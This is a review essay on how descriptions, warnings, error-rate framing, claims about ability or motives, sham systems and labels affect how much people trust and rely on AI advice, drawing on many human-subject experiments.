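In their review *Trust in Automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) sorted the findings of 127 studies into three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines in general, which varies with culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as the difficulty of the task and how confident the person feels. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system, including its reputation and their experience with similar ones. When a description leaves out accuracy, all three can shape how accurate people assume the system is.

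In the loan experiment, people with a higher propensity to trust automated systems switched to the AI's advice more often (a correlation of .271) and agreed with it more often (.277). By this measure, disposition accounts for about 7% of the variation in switching, about as much as the five descriptions of accuracy did in the speed-dating experiment. More trusting people accepted more of the right advice but also gave up more of their own right answers. Because the AI was more accurate than they were, they still did slightly better overall. He and colleagues measured this propensity after the task, so it may partly reflect how people felt about the system they had just used. In the follow-up, the correlation with switching was only .102, or about 1% of the variation.

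The disposition to trust AI also differs between countries. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 17 countries in which people in Brazil, India, China and South Africa trusted AI more than people in Britain, Australia, Japan and France. Younger people generally trusted it more than older people, but in China and South Korea the reverse was true. Most of the experiments described so far recruited students or online workers, many of them American, and people elsewhere may not share their assumptions about an AI whose accuracy isn't described.

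In *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009) asked 53 American students how often an automated system would perform as its designers intended, without naming a particular system. The average answer was about 89%. Roughly two in five students said they had a specific system in mind, and they named simple, dependable ones such as cash machines and car navigation. Mayer and colleagues worry that people expect the same of complicated systems that are less reliable.

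The students and the lie-detection participants were answering different questions when they gave estimates of 89% and 60%. A cash machine that works as intended gives out the right money, but even a well-made lie detector will often be wrong because detecting lies is hard. People evidently take some account of the task's difficulty, so there can be no single default accuracy for "an AI". The students also didn't hold their expectation very firmly. About ten minutes later, a short description of a warehouse-management system moved their average up to 95% or down to 72%, depending on which version they heard.

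Experience with a similar system can also mislead people. Mayer and colleagues describe a study by Chappell (1997) in which some participants practised with a faultless version of an automated system. The next day, everyone used a version that was 90% reliable. Participants who had practised were less likely to notice its first failures than those who had never used the system. A neutral description of a new system would not change an expectation like theirs.

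### The belief that machines should be near perfect

Many people have high expectations of automation. Human-factors researchers call this the perfect-automation schema, a belief that machines either work almost without fault or are broken. It makes people trust automation highly at first but lose that trust easily.

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) is the standard demonstration. Students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted it, even when it was reliable. Telling them why the aid might err prevented this distrust, but it also raised trust in the aid when that trust was unwarranted.

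A steep fall in trust after one error isn't necessarily irrational. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that a machine is sound, with an accuracy of 99%, and a 10% chance that it is defective, with an accuracy of 70%. They expect it to be right 96% of the time. Then they see it make a mistake:

1. The chance of a sound machine and a mistake is 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009.
2. The chance of a defective machine and a mistake is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030.
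3. The chance that the machine is sound is now 0.009 ÷ 0.039 = 23%.
4. The accuracy they should expect is 0.23 × 99% + 0.77 × 70% = 77%.

After one mistake, the person who believed machines were nearly perfect expects accuracy 19 points lower than before. Suppose someone else expects 80%, and holds this belief about as firmly as if they had seen the machine get eight cases right out of ten. After a mistake they should expect 8 out of 11, or 73%, a fall of only seven points. Their estimate falls less because they already expected some mistakes, whereas the first person has strong evidence that this machine is defective.

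A large drop in trust shows only that people started with a high, all-or-nothing expectation. To show that they overreact, researchers have to find that people end up underestimating the system's actual reliability. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites several experiments in which people underestimated imperfect aids, and suggests the belief in perfect automation as a likely cause. Li and colleagues report that people lose trust in AI faster than trust in other people, and that an error on an easy task reduces trust more than an error on a hard one. The second finding makes sense if people take an easy mistake as a sign that something is badly wrong with the system.

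If unrealistic expectations cause the loss of trust after errors, warning people in advance should reduce it. Mayer and colleagues cite a study by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu (2002) in which pilots who knew that an automated system was imperfect reduced their reliance on it less after it made errors than pilots who did not know. When participants are told nothing about accuracy, they may therefore trust the system a good deal at the start of an experiment and lose that trust unusually sharply once they see errors.

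### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known papers seem to disagree about how much people trust an algorithm at first. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether to bet on forecasts by a statistical model or by a human, either themselves or someone else. Some participants first saw the model make forecasts, including wrong ones. They were less confident in the model and less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't seen its forecasts, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

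In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore gave people numerical advice on questions such as how much a person in a photograph weighed, or how high a song would rank in the charts. Everyone got the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. Those who read that it came from an algorithm moved their estimates further toward it.

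The timing of the measurements explains most of the conflict. Logg and colleagues measured reliance before people had any evidence that the algorithm made mistakes, while Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion among people who had seen it make them. Both results would follow if people expect algorithms to perform well and are disappointed when they see errors. On this reading, people who get a neutral description and no feedback should start out with a favorable view of the system. The term "algorithm aversion" is misleading if it suggests that people dislike algorithms from the outset.

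Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for algorithmic advice weakened when the alternative was their own judgement rather than another person's. People face this same choice in the two-stage task, and Zhang and colleagues cite work that points to a basic bias toward trusting one's own abilities over a system's. Professionals who regularly made forecasts also gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. A physician and a student who read the same neutral sentence may therefore start from very different assumptions about the system's accuracy.

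Reliance also depends on the subject. In a study by Yeomans and others, cited by He and colleagues, people were reluctant to use a system that predicted which jokes others would find funny, although it did better than they did. People seem readier to accept an algorithm's answer when they think the question has an objective one. In a later study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The two-stage task should encourage reliance by giving people full control over the final answer, but discourage it by pitting the system against their own judgement.

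### Default beliefs about language models

Even when nothing is said about a language model's accuracy, the fluent reasons it usually gives with its advice can affect how accurate people think it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with the models' usual explanations. Participants judged how likely each answer was to be correct, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Their judgements improved when the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's confidence.

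This measures something slightly different from a prior expectation, since people were judging particular answers after reading the arguments for them. But it is closer to how people encounter these systems. Even if an experimenter leaves accuracy out of the introduction, a page of confident prose will still influence what people assume about the system's accuracy. Two groups who read the same neutral description may form different impressions only because one model writes longer answers.

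The lie-detection experiment also measured what accuracy people expect, though its participants were told only that the guesses came from an "artificial intelligence (AI) system" and saw no reasons for them. They expected 60% accuracy, only slightly above the 56% GPT-4 had achieved on the full set of transcripts. They went wrong when the researchers showed them an unrepresentative selection of its guesses. Whether people overestimate a language model may depend a good deal on whether they see its explanations, as well as on the task.

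We can't assume that these numbers still hold. The speed-dating results date from 2019, and He and colleagues ran their main experiment when Delta was the current coronavirus variant, about a year before ChatGPT appeared. The students in 2009 thought of cash machines, and few participants in these later studies would have thought of a chatbot when they read that a "model" or "system" was advising them. A participant today who reads "an AI" probably does think of a chatbot, and is influenced by whatever experience they have had with one.

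The accuracy of AI systems has also changed. On the factual statements that Agarwal and colleagues used, a person who expected 75% accuracy would have slightly overestimated GPT-4o in 2024 and underestimated GPT-5.6 Sol by more than ten percentage points in 2026. People given the same neutral description could therefore rely too much on AI advice in one year and too little two years later, even if their beliefs about its accuracy stayed the same.

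## Success rates, error rates and warnings

A system that is right 80% of the time can also be described as wrong 20% of the time. People often respond differently to these two descriptions, even though they give the same information, an effect that psychologists call attribute framing. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, describe a 1988 experiment in which people rated a medical treatment as more effective when they read that it had a "50% success rate" than when they read that it had a "50% failure rate". A designer who wants people to think about errors can therefore state the error rate instead of the accuracy, or warn people, without figures, that the system makes mistakes.

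### The same accuracy in two wordings

Kamada and colleagues tested the effect of wording on 91 people, who each answered ten pairs of questions. One question in each pair used the word "correct", and the other gave the equivalent figure with the word "incorrect". Answers differed significantly in four pairs. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in about one pair in twenty, so the effect is probably real, but it doesn't occur at every level of accuracy.

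The effect of wording disappeared when accuracy was close to 100%, probably because wording only sways people who are undecided. Nearly everyone will use a system that is 99% correct, and reading "1% incorrect" gives them little reason to change their minds, because the small number offsets the negative word. At 70% correct, many more people are undecided, and both the word and the number in "30% incorrect" discourage them from using the system.

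Probability weighting can't explain why people would be warier of an error rate than of a success rate. With the weights that Kamada and colleagues estimated, a system described as "10% incorrect" should seem 84% accurate, while one described as "90% correct" should seem 81% accurate. If an error rate does put people off, it may be because it makes them picture the failures.

Earlier studies of wording had conflicting results. Vicente and Matute cite work by Lacson and others (2005), in which people used an aid differently depending on whether it was described as "80% correct" or "20% incorrect". The aid helped them spot a letter among other letters. Vicente and Matute also cite Kim and Song, who found no difference between the two wordings. In Kim and Song's studies, people who read either figure trusted the AI less, and accepted less of its advice, than people who read no figure.

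### The Deusto experiments

Vicente and Matute then ran three experiments at the University of Deusto in Spain. Participants played doctors detecting a fictitious disease. They looked at images of tissue samples and classified each as positive or negative by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. They classified 60 samples with an AI's recommendation on the screen and then 25 more after learning the AI had been switched off.

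The AI was biased. It was right on 50 of the 60 samples and wrong on the other ten. Those ten all had the same 60/40 colour split, with the same colour in the majority. A participant who made an error on them had followed the AI's wrong advice. If they kept making the same error after the AI was turned off, they had picked up its bias.

In the first experiment, 175 students each read one of three descriptions. One group read a neutral description that said the system "offers recommendations to help doctors to classify tissue samples". The other two groups read the same sentence, but one was also told that 80% of the recommendations were correct and the other that 20% were wrong. The true error rate was 16.7%.

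The second experiment replaced the figures with a general warning. All 198 participants, recruited online, read that such systems can help to reduce human error. About half also read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased and make wrong recommendations. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group who read the warning but worked without the AI throughout.

| Experiment | Description | Errors on the critical samples, AI on | Errors on the same kind of sample, AI off |
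|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neutral | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2 | Warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, people who read that the system was "20% wrong" followed less than half as much wrong advice as people who read the neutral description. The difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the assisted phase, because the neutral group followed more wrong advice over time while the "20% wrong" group stayed cautious. The "80% correct" group fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy, but the seven-point gap between the two wordings could easily be due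 to chance in groups of 64 and 52 people. There is stronger evidence that giving an error rate works better than giving no figure.

Stating the error rate may have made people look at the cells before accepting the label. It doesn't seem to have worked by changing how accurate they thought the AI was. Afterwards, the neutral group estimated that 22% of the recommendations had been wrong, the "20% wrong" group 27%, and the "80% correct" group 35%. The neutral group's estimate was closest to the truth, yet that group followed the most wrong advice, because knowing roughly how often a system errs doesn't help much if a person isn't looking for the errors when they occur.

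The general warning nearly halved how often people followed wrong advice in the second experiment but, with the same wording, made almost no difference in the third. In the two experiments combined, people who read the warning followed about 24% of the wrong advice, compared with about 32% for people who did not read it. This benefit was modest, and people who read the warning still made many more errors than people who had no AI.

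In the third experiment, the AI also helped on samples with the opposite 40/60 split. People without it misclassified 13% of these samples, while the two groups that had it misclassified 5% and 3%. But across all 60 samples, people made errors about 6% of the time with the AI and 3% without it.

Some of the AI's bias remained in people's decisions after the AI was switched off. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning still made significantly more errors on the critical samples than people who had never used it, while those who had read the warning did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning protected people from the bias, but the two groups that had used the AI did not differ significantly from each other, which weakens that evidence.

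The unassisted phase also included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no correct answer. People without a bias should label about half of them each way. In the second experiment, people's labels matched the AI's mistake 59% of the time with the warning and 66% without it, which is not a significant difference. The wording had no significant effect on how people labelled these samples in the first experiment either. A warning may make people check clear cases, but there is no sign that it stops them from repeating the AI's mistake when the evidence is ambiguous.

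### Telling right advice from wrong

A warning can reduce over-reliance in two ways. People may get better at spotting wrong advice, or they may simply accept less advice of every kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two. Applied to advice, it needs two numbers: the share of right advice that a person accepts and the share of wrong advice that they accept. A function called *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes 0.5 and 84% becomes 1. Then:

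- sensitivity, or *d*′ = *z*(right advice accepted) − *z*(wrong advice accepted)
- leaning, or *c* = −½ [*z*(right advice accepted) + *z*(wrong advice accepted)]

Sensitivity is the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and it is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. Leaning is a general tendency to accept or reject advice, with negative values for accepting and positive values for rejecting.

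Suppose a person accepts 84% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice on questions with two possible answers. The table shows two ways they might respond to a warning and how accurate their final answers would be with a good AI and a poor one.

| Person | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | *d*′ | *c* | Final accuracy, AI 90% right | Final accuracy, AI 50% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
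| Before the warning | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 81% | 67% |
| More reluctant | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 | 69% | 69% |
| More discerning | 84% | 31% | 1.5 | −0.25 | 83% | 77% |

Both responses cut the acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 31%. But the reluctant person's accuracy with the good AI falls by twelve percentage points, because most of the advice they now reject is right. If an experiment measured only over-reliance, the two responses would look equally successful.

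Feedback can also change how much people rely on an AI system without helping them tell its good advice from its bad advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who learned the correct answers adjusted how much they relied on a language model to match its accuracy, but they were no more likely to follow its advice when it was true.

### An instruction to be sceptical

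In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested whether telling people to be sceptical would help. Their 131 participants either sorted geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to work out, or judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated. Each person classified 216 images alone and, on a later day, 216 with advice from a supposed AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three blocks, and finally 90% again.

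All participants read that the AI was very good at the task but might make some errors. One group read that they should use its classifications. The other group also read that its errors could be obvious to humans and that human intuition was useful for spotting them. This group was told to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

Peters and Scharlau used a signal detection measure, *d*′, to assess how well people told the two kinds of image apart, regardless of which label they tended to favour, and compared each person's score with and without advice. Overall, the advice raised *d*′ by 0.89 in the group that got only the information and by 0.85 in the group also told to be sceptical. The sceptical group gained about 0.13 less when the advice was right. Wrong advice did them slightly less harm, but that difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

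Peters and Scharlau conclude that the instruction made performance worse, but the difference is tiny. Their counts of accepted and rejected advice imply that 79.2% of final answers were right with the instruction and 79.4% without it. The result also varied across the four versions of the experiment. The instruction seemed to help people who sorted shapes in the laboratory and to hurt those who did the same task online.

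We can also apply the formulas directly to the advice, using the cases where a person's answer on the first day differed from the AI's:

| Group | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | *d*′ for advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | 74.0% | 34.8% | 1.04 |
| Told to be sceptical | 74.4% | 34.3% | 1.06 |

People in both groups could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, though some of their changes in classification would have happened without any advice, since people don't always classify the same image the same way on different days. The instruction had almost no effect on sensitivity or leaning, and it made no clear difference to people's average trust or distrust. Most likely, one more paragraph of caution did very little for people who already knew that the AI made errors.

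### Disclosing a model's limitations

A description can also explain how a system fails. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each image came with a melanoma risk score, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Participants then rated how much they trusted the prediction and how accurate they thought it was.

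Before the task, some participants saw no example predictions. Others saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

People who learned about the limitation trusted the individual predictions *more* than people who saw no examples, with average ratings of about 73 and 67 out of 100. Disclosing a false-alarm rate also raised trust in the sonar experiment by Knocton and colleagues. But the two groups in the skin-lesion study also differed in whether they saw examples. The fairest comparison is with people who saw the same kind of examples without the altered images, and that difference was not significant. The higher trust may therefore come from getting more information of any kind.

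The effect appeared only when people rated individual predictions. In a questionnaire about the system as a whole, the groups no longer differed once Ventura and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as people's general tendency to trust AI. The particular lesions people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how closely trust in the predictions matched the AI's actual performance, and the introduction added about three percentage points.

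Participants learned about the limitation once, at the start, and it applied to the whole system. They could tell which predictions to doubt only from the reliability score, which everyone saw, so the experiment can't show whether warnings about single cases work better. Participants also never had to make a decision based on a prediction, so we don't know whether they would have relied on the AI any differently.

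### Why scepticism sometimes helps

The Deusto experiments and the one by Peters and Scharlau differ in several ways that affect how much scepticism can help. The most important is probably whether people could check the advice. Participants in the Deusto task could check it by looking at the cells, and those without the AI got about 97% of the samples right. In Peters and Scharlau's experiment, people working alone were right about 66% of the time, so when they disagreed with the AI, they were often the ones who were wrong.

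This also changes how much accuracy people lose by ignoring the advice. Someone who ignored the Deusto AI entirely would have lost little, since they would still have done better than the AI, which was right 83% of the time. In Peters and Scharlau's task, they would have scored about 13 percentage points below the AI, which was right on about 80% of the images.

The AIs' errors also differed in how predictable they were. The Deusto AI always failed on the same kind of sample, so a person who caught one mistake could expect the next. Peters and Scharlau made their AI err at random, so people couldn't learn when to expect a mistake. Whether the mistake was a false alarm or a missed disease seems to matter less. In the first Deusto experiment, people made more errors when the AI's mistake was to call healthy tissue diseased, but the two later experiments found no reliable difference.

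The Deusto messages also didn't lead people to reject good advice. When the AI was right, people's error rates were about the same with and without the message about errors. This doesn't prove that people became more discerning about advice in general, because they could tell from the cells alone which recommendations to reject. On a harder task, the same caution might have led them to give fewer correct answers, as it did to a small extent in Peters and Scharlau's study.

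On some tasks, people find an AI system's wrong answers more convincing than its right ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. When a language model gave an answer without an explanation or sources, people agreed with 78.2% of its wrong answers and 67.2% of its right ones. The researchers attribute this to their choice of difficult questions and don't expect it to hold generally. Where it does, a warning that makes people rely on what seems plausible will lead them to reject a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones.

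Finally, the Deusto control groups read nothing about errors, while everyone in the study by Peters and Scharlau read that errors could occur. The Deusto comparison therefore measures the effect of mentioning errors at all, and the comparison by Peters and Scharlau measures the effect of emphasizing them.

### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

Most people encounter such warnings as small print in a chatbot. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak and colleagues tested this warning in a randomised trial with 186 medical students. The students read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen. Part of the trial compared students who saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes with students who saw the feedback without it.

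The warning did not change how readily the students took the advice. They gave ChatGPT's advice much less weight than people usually give to advice in such experiments, according to *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, which discusses the trial. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that a source can have so little credibility that further warnings have no effect. The trial can't show whether a warning makes people better at telling good advice from bad, because the researchers wrote the cases to fit both diagnoses and so there was no mistake to find. The warning could only have changed which diagnosis the students leaned towards.

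Other tests of disclaimers give mixed results. Peters and Scharlau cite one study in which a disclaimer before a chatbot conversation did not change people's attitudes to the chatbot's answers, and another, by Bo and others, in which disclaimers reduced over-reliance. The disclaimer in the second study stayed on the screen throughout, which may be why it worked. But constant display can't be enough by itself, since the medical students saw their warning together with the advice and it had no effect.

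Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people deal with false answers from AI systems, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. They separate three steps that most experiments combine: suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and deciding whether to use it. A general warning acts on the first step. If checking takes a long time, or people don't know how, suspicion alone may change nothing, or may only make them trust everything less. One of the studies they reviewed made people more sceptical of AI in general without significantly reducing the influence of particular false claims.

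A warning can also reduce trust in a model that has little wrong with it. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and others (2024) in which people were less likely to trust a fair model after reading an explicit warning about bias.

Warnings about where a system fails look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera and others in which people read descriptions of the kinds of cases an AI tended to get wrong. In three tasks, these people became better at checking for errors and relied on the AI more appropriately. Such descriptions let people examine the risky cases and accept the rest, which they can't do with a single error rate for the whole system. In the Deusto task, advice to double-check samples with nearly equal numbers of dark and light cells would have covered every mistake the AI made. But a designer can only write such a warning after finding out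 where the system fails.

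## Praise, labels and other descriptions without numbers

Most descriptions that people meet outside experiments don't mention errors. An advertisement calls a model the most advanced of its family, a company presents its chatbot as caring, or a letter mentions only that "an algorithm" helped with a decision. These descriptions don't give people a stated accuracy to compare with their own confidence, but they can still change how people rate a system, what they expect from it, how well they perform with it and how much of its output they use. Most experiments have measured only some of these outcomes, and one often changes without the others.

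### Claims about ability

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 American online workers read a web page about a language model and then collaborate with one. The page gave the model's name and release year and rated its reasoning, speed and creativity from 1 to 4, but gave no accuracy figure. A third of the participants read about the model they then used, a third read about a stronger one ("oversold"), and a third read about a weaker one ("undersold"). Someone who used GPT-3.5, for example, might have read about GPT-5, or the reverse.

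Before using the model, the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 and the undersold group at 4.79. Everyone then did three tasks with it: recreating a picture, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny phrases to fit strings of letters. Afterwards the ratings were closer together, but the oversold group's were still higher, even though that group had weaker models on average. Nobody can oversell the best model in a family or undersell the worst, so two-thirds of the oversold group used the bottom model and two-thirds of the undersold group used the top one.

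The quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5, depended on the model, but the description had no detectable effect. Each step up in model raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations, while each step up in description, from undersold to accurate or from accurate to oversold, raised it by 0.14, which is not distinguishable from zero. Overselling could still have a modest benefit, especially since the scores were noisy. The correlation between GPT-5's scores and those of human raters was only roughly .30, about the same as the correlation among the human raters.

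The description may have changed how people worked. On the phrase-inventing task, the oversold group sent more and shorter messages, and their final phrases were about twice as similar to the model's wording. That looks like greater reliance, but the oversold group was also using weaker models, which may explain some of the difference.

Morabito and colleagues explain why their result may not apply to advice. A model that helps people write produces most of the text whatever they believe about it, but when people accept or reject a recommendation, their trust directly affects whether the final answer is right. Overselling a model could therefore harm a loan officer's decisions more than a job applicant's letter.

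### Claims about motives

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues varied what 310 participants read about a chatbot's intentions. The participants talked to a chatbot for mental health support and considered whether they would recommend it to a friend. According to Scientific American, one group read that the chatbot was an ordinary text-completion program with no motives, another that its training had given it empathy, and the third that it was manipulative and would be nice only to sell a service. About half of the participants used a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the rest used a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

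People who used the GPT-3 chatbot gave it these average ratings out of 7:

| Introduction | Trustworthy | Empathetic | Gives effective advice | Would recommend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 5.13 | 5.24 | 4.52 | 4.83 |
| No motives | 4.59 | 4.15 | 3.65 | 3.89 |
| Manipulative | 3.81 | 3.88 | 3.58 | 3.83 |

People gave higher ratings on all four questions after the caring introduction. The manipulative one mainly lowered trust and hardly changed how effective people thought the advice was. These results are consistent, since people can distrust a program's motives and still think its advice is effective. The "no motives" introduction isn't fully neutral, because calling a program run-of-the-mill may lower expectations. The caring introduction may therefore have raised ratings by less, compared with no introduction, than the difference shown in the table.

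The introduction made no significant difference to any rating of ELIZA. Average trust was about 2 out of 7 in all three groups, and people strongly agreed that the program often said things that made no sense. Praise apparently does little to raise ratings of a system that is so obviously poor.

People were also less likely to believe a negative description than a caring or neutral one. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of those who read the caring introduction came to see the chatbot as caring, and 79% of those who read the neutral one agreed with it, but only 44% of those who read the negative one did. For the GPT-3 chatbot alone, Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) reports that 24% accepted the negative introduction.

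Some of the study's larger differences come from grouping people by the motive they perceived rather than the one they had read about. Among GPT-3 users, those who thought the chatbot was caring rated its trustworthiness at 5.17, compared with 2.38 for those who thought it was manipulative. That gap is twice as large as the one between people who had read the corresponding introductions. It doesn't show that beliefs about motives affected trust, though, because someone who had a useless conversation may have concluded afterwards that the chatbot was manipulative.

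The same problem affects the claim that descriptions set off a feedback loop. The claim is plausible because a language model responds to the user's tone, so a suspicious user may get colder replies and become more suspicious. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that when people perceived manipulation, the language on both sides became more negative over time, but an unpleasant conversation could also have caused that perception. When people perceived caring, only the chatbot's messages became more positive, and on only one of two measures. If the loop is real, a description can change the advice itself, so two groups using the same model may receive different advice.

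### Help from an AI that doesn't exist

Researchers can isolate the effect of a description by describing an AI that doesn't exist. They call this a sham system, by analogy with a placebo pill. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports experiments in which 369 people and then another 100 solved word puzzles, in some cases believing that an AI was adapting the task to them. This belief made them expect to do better, and afterwards they still thought they had. People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, though this may only be because people who are good at puzzles expect to do well.

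Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried to produce the opposite effect. Their 64 participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and chose which of two letters it had been. They wore electrodes that supposedly let an AI measure their stress and adjust the pace. One group read that the AI was reliable and had improved people's performance and reduced their stress. The other read that it was unreliable and risky, and had worsened performance and increased stress. Everyone did the task twice, once with the AI supposedly on and once with it off.

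Participants estimated that they would get, or had got, about 13 more letters right out of 200 with the AI on. They actually got between one and two more right (90.1% compared with 89.4%) and responded only seven milliseconds faster.

The negative description didn't measurably change any of this. Kloft and colleagues conclude that the placebo effect persists despite negative descriptions, but 64 people are too few to show that the wording made no difference. On a seven-point question about overall performance, the negative group's answers were about half a point lower, and the true difference could plausibly be anything from zero to a full point. No group read a neutral description, so we don't know what people would have expected without either text.

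In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), participants used a computer mouse that supposedly contained AI. They expected it to help, but they pointed no better with it and didn't rate their performance higher afterwards. The paper suggests that their familiarity with mice may have kept the expectation from affecting their ratings. People can feel at once whether a mouse has improved, whereas those solving puzzles can't tell how hard the puzzles would have been without the AI.

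Sham systems may have a larger effect on how much risk people take. Kloft and colleagues cite an experiment by Villa and others in which people who expected a lot from a non-existent AI took greater risks than they did without the sham system. Risk-taking is closer to reliance than reaction time is, because these people exposed themselves to losses while counting on help they weren't getting.

### Why a negative description can fail

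Some people don't take in the description they are given. In a second experiment, Kloft and colleagues gave the negative description to 90 people online. About half had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. They expected only about 3 more right answers out of 200 with the AI, while those who could continue regardless expected 20 more. But even the people who had to answer correctly expected the AI to make them somewhat faster.

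Participants' reasons suggest that their existing beliefs about AI limited the influence of a paragraph about one system. They described AI as a helpful assistant in 64 of 180 written explanations and expressed trust in AI generally in 27. They expected this system to get in the way in only 13. One person reasoned that "AI models enhance our performances" and that this one would too.

Such a person needn't be ignoring the description. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that an AI will help them, and that a text like this is twice as likely to describe a harmful AI as a helpful one. After reading it, they should still put the chance that the AI will help at:

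0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 2) = 67%

Participants in an experiment would expect harm only if the text were more than four times as likely to describe a harmful AI. They have reason to doubt that it is, since it would be odd to build an assistant that makes people worse at their task and then ask them to use it.

A negative description can also make people investigate. Ruby Liu, one of the researchers on the chatbot study, told MIT News that the warning about manipulation may have prompted people to form their own opinion. People who watched the GPT-3 chatbot for a sales pitch presumably found none, whereas those who checked in the Deusto experiments could find real mistakes.

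### Names and human-like language

Even a neutral description has to use some term for the system. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues gave each of 397 people, most of them British, one of ten terms for a system without saying what the system did. On a five-point scale of competence, "computer" scored 4.23, "artificial intelligence" 4.01, "algorithm" 3.74 and "sophisticated statistical model" 3.44. But the term made no significant difference when the same people judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at thirteen specific tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness.

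In a second experiment, 622 people read a short story about an employee called Chris. In the story, a manager or a system either assigned Chris a machine part to check or evaluated Chris's calls with customers. People then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the manager or system to do this well.

| Decision-maker | Trust in assigning work | Trust in evaluating work |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.38 | 4.61 |
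| Computer program | 5.28 | 2.66 |
| Robot | 5.14 | 3.04 |
| Artificial intelligence | 4.94 | 2.48 |
| Automated system | 4.86 | 2.77 |
| Algorithm | 4.73 | 3.06 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.60 | 3.67 |

People trusted the "sophisticated statistical model" least for assigning work, but more than any other system for evaluating work. No term was the most trusted for every task, so an experimenter can't choose a neutral one without considering the task. The task also affected trust more than the name did. Changing the task moved trust in "artificial intelligence" by about 2.5 points, while changing the name never moved trust by more than 1.2 points.

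Differences of this size can still change a study's conclusion. Langer and colleagues took their stories from a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee, who found that people trusted an algorithm to assign work about as much as they trusted a manager. They got the same result with "computer program" and "robot", but with the other four terms people trusted the system significantly less than the manager. One of those four was "algorithm", the word Lee used, so vocabulary can't be the only reason the two studies differ.

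All of these are ratings of imaginary systems from before ChatGPT, and participants never had to act on advice.

Longer descriptions can make a system sound human by saying it "knows", "decides" or "tells" people things. Critics worry that such language leads people to trust AI too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested this with 954 people and eight pairs of fictitious products, such as two tutoring apps. In each pair, they gave one product, chosen at random, a human-like description and the other a technical one. When people chose which product they would trust more for their own use, they picked the one with the human-like description 51% of the time. The study collected almost 5,000 choices, so any overall preference must be small.

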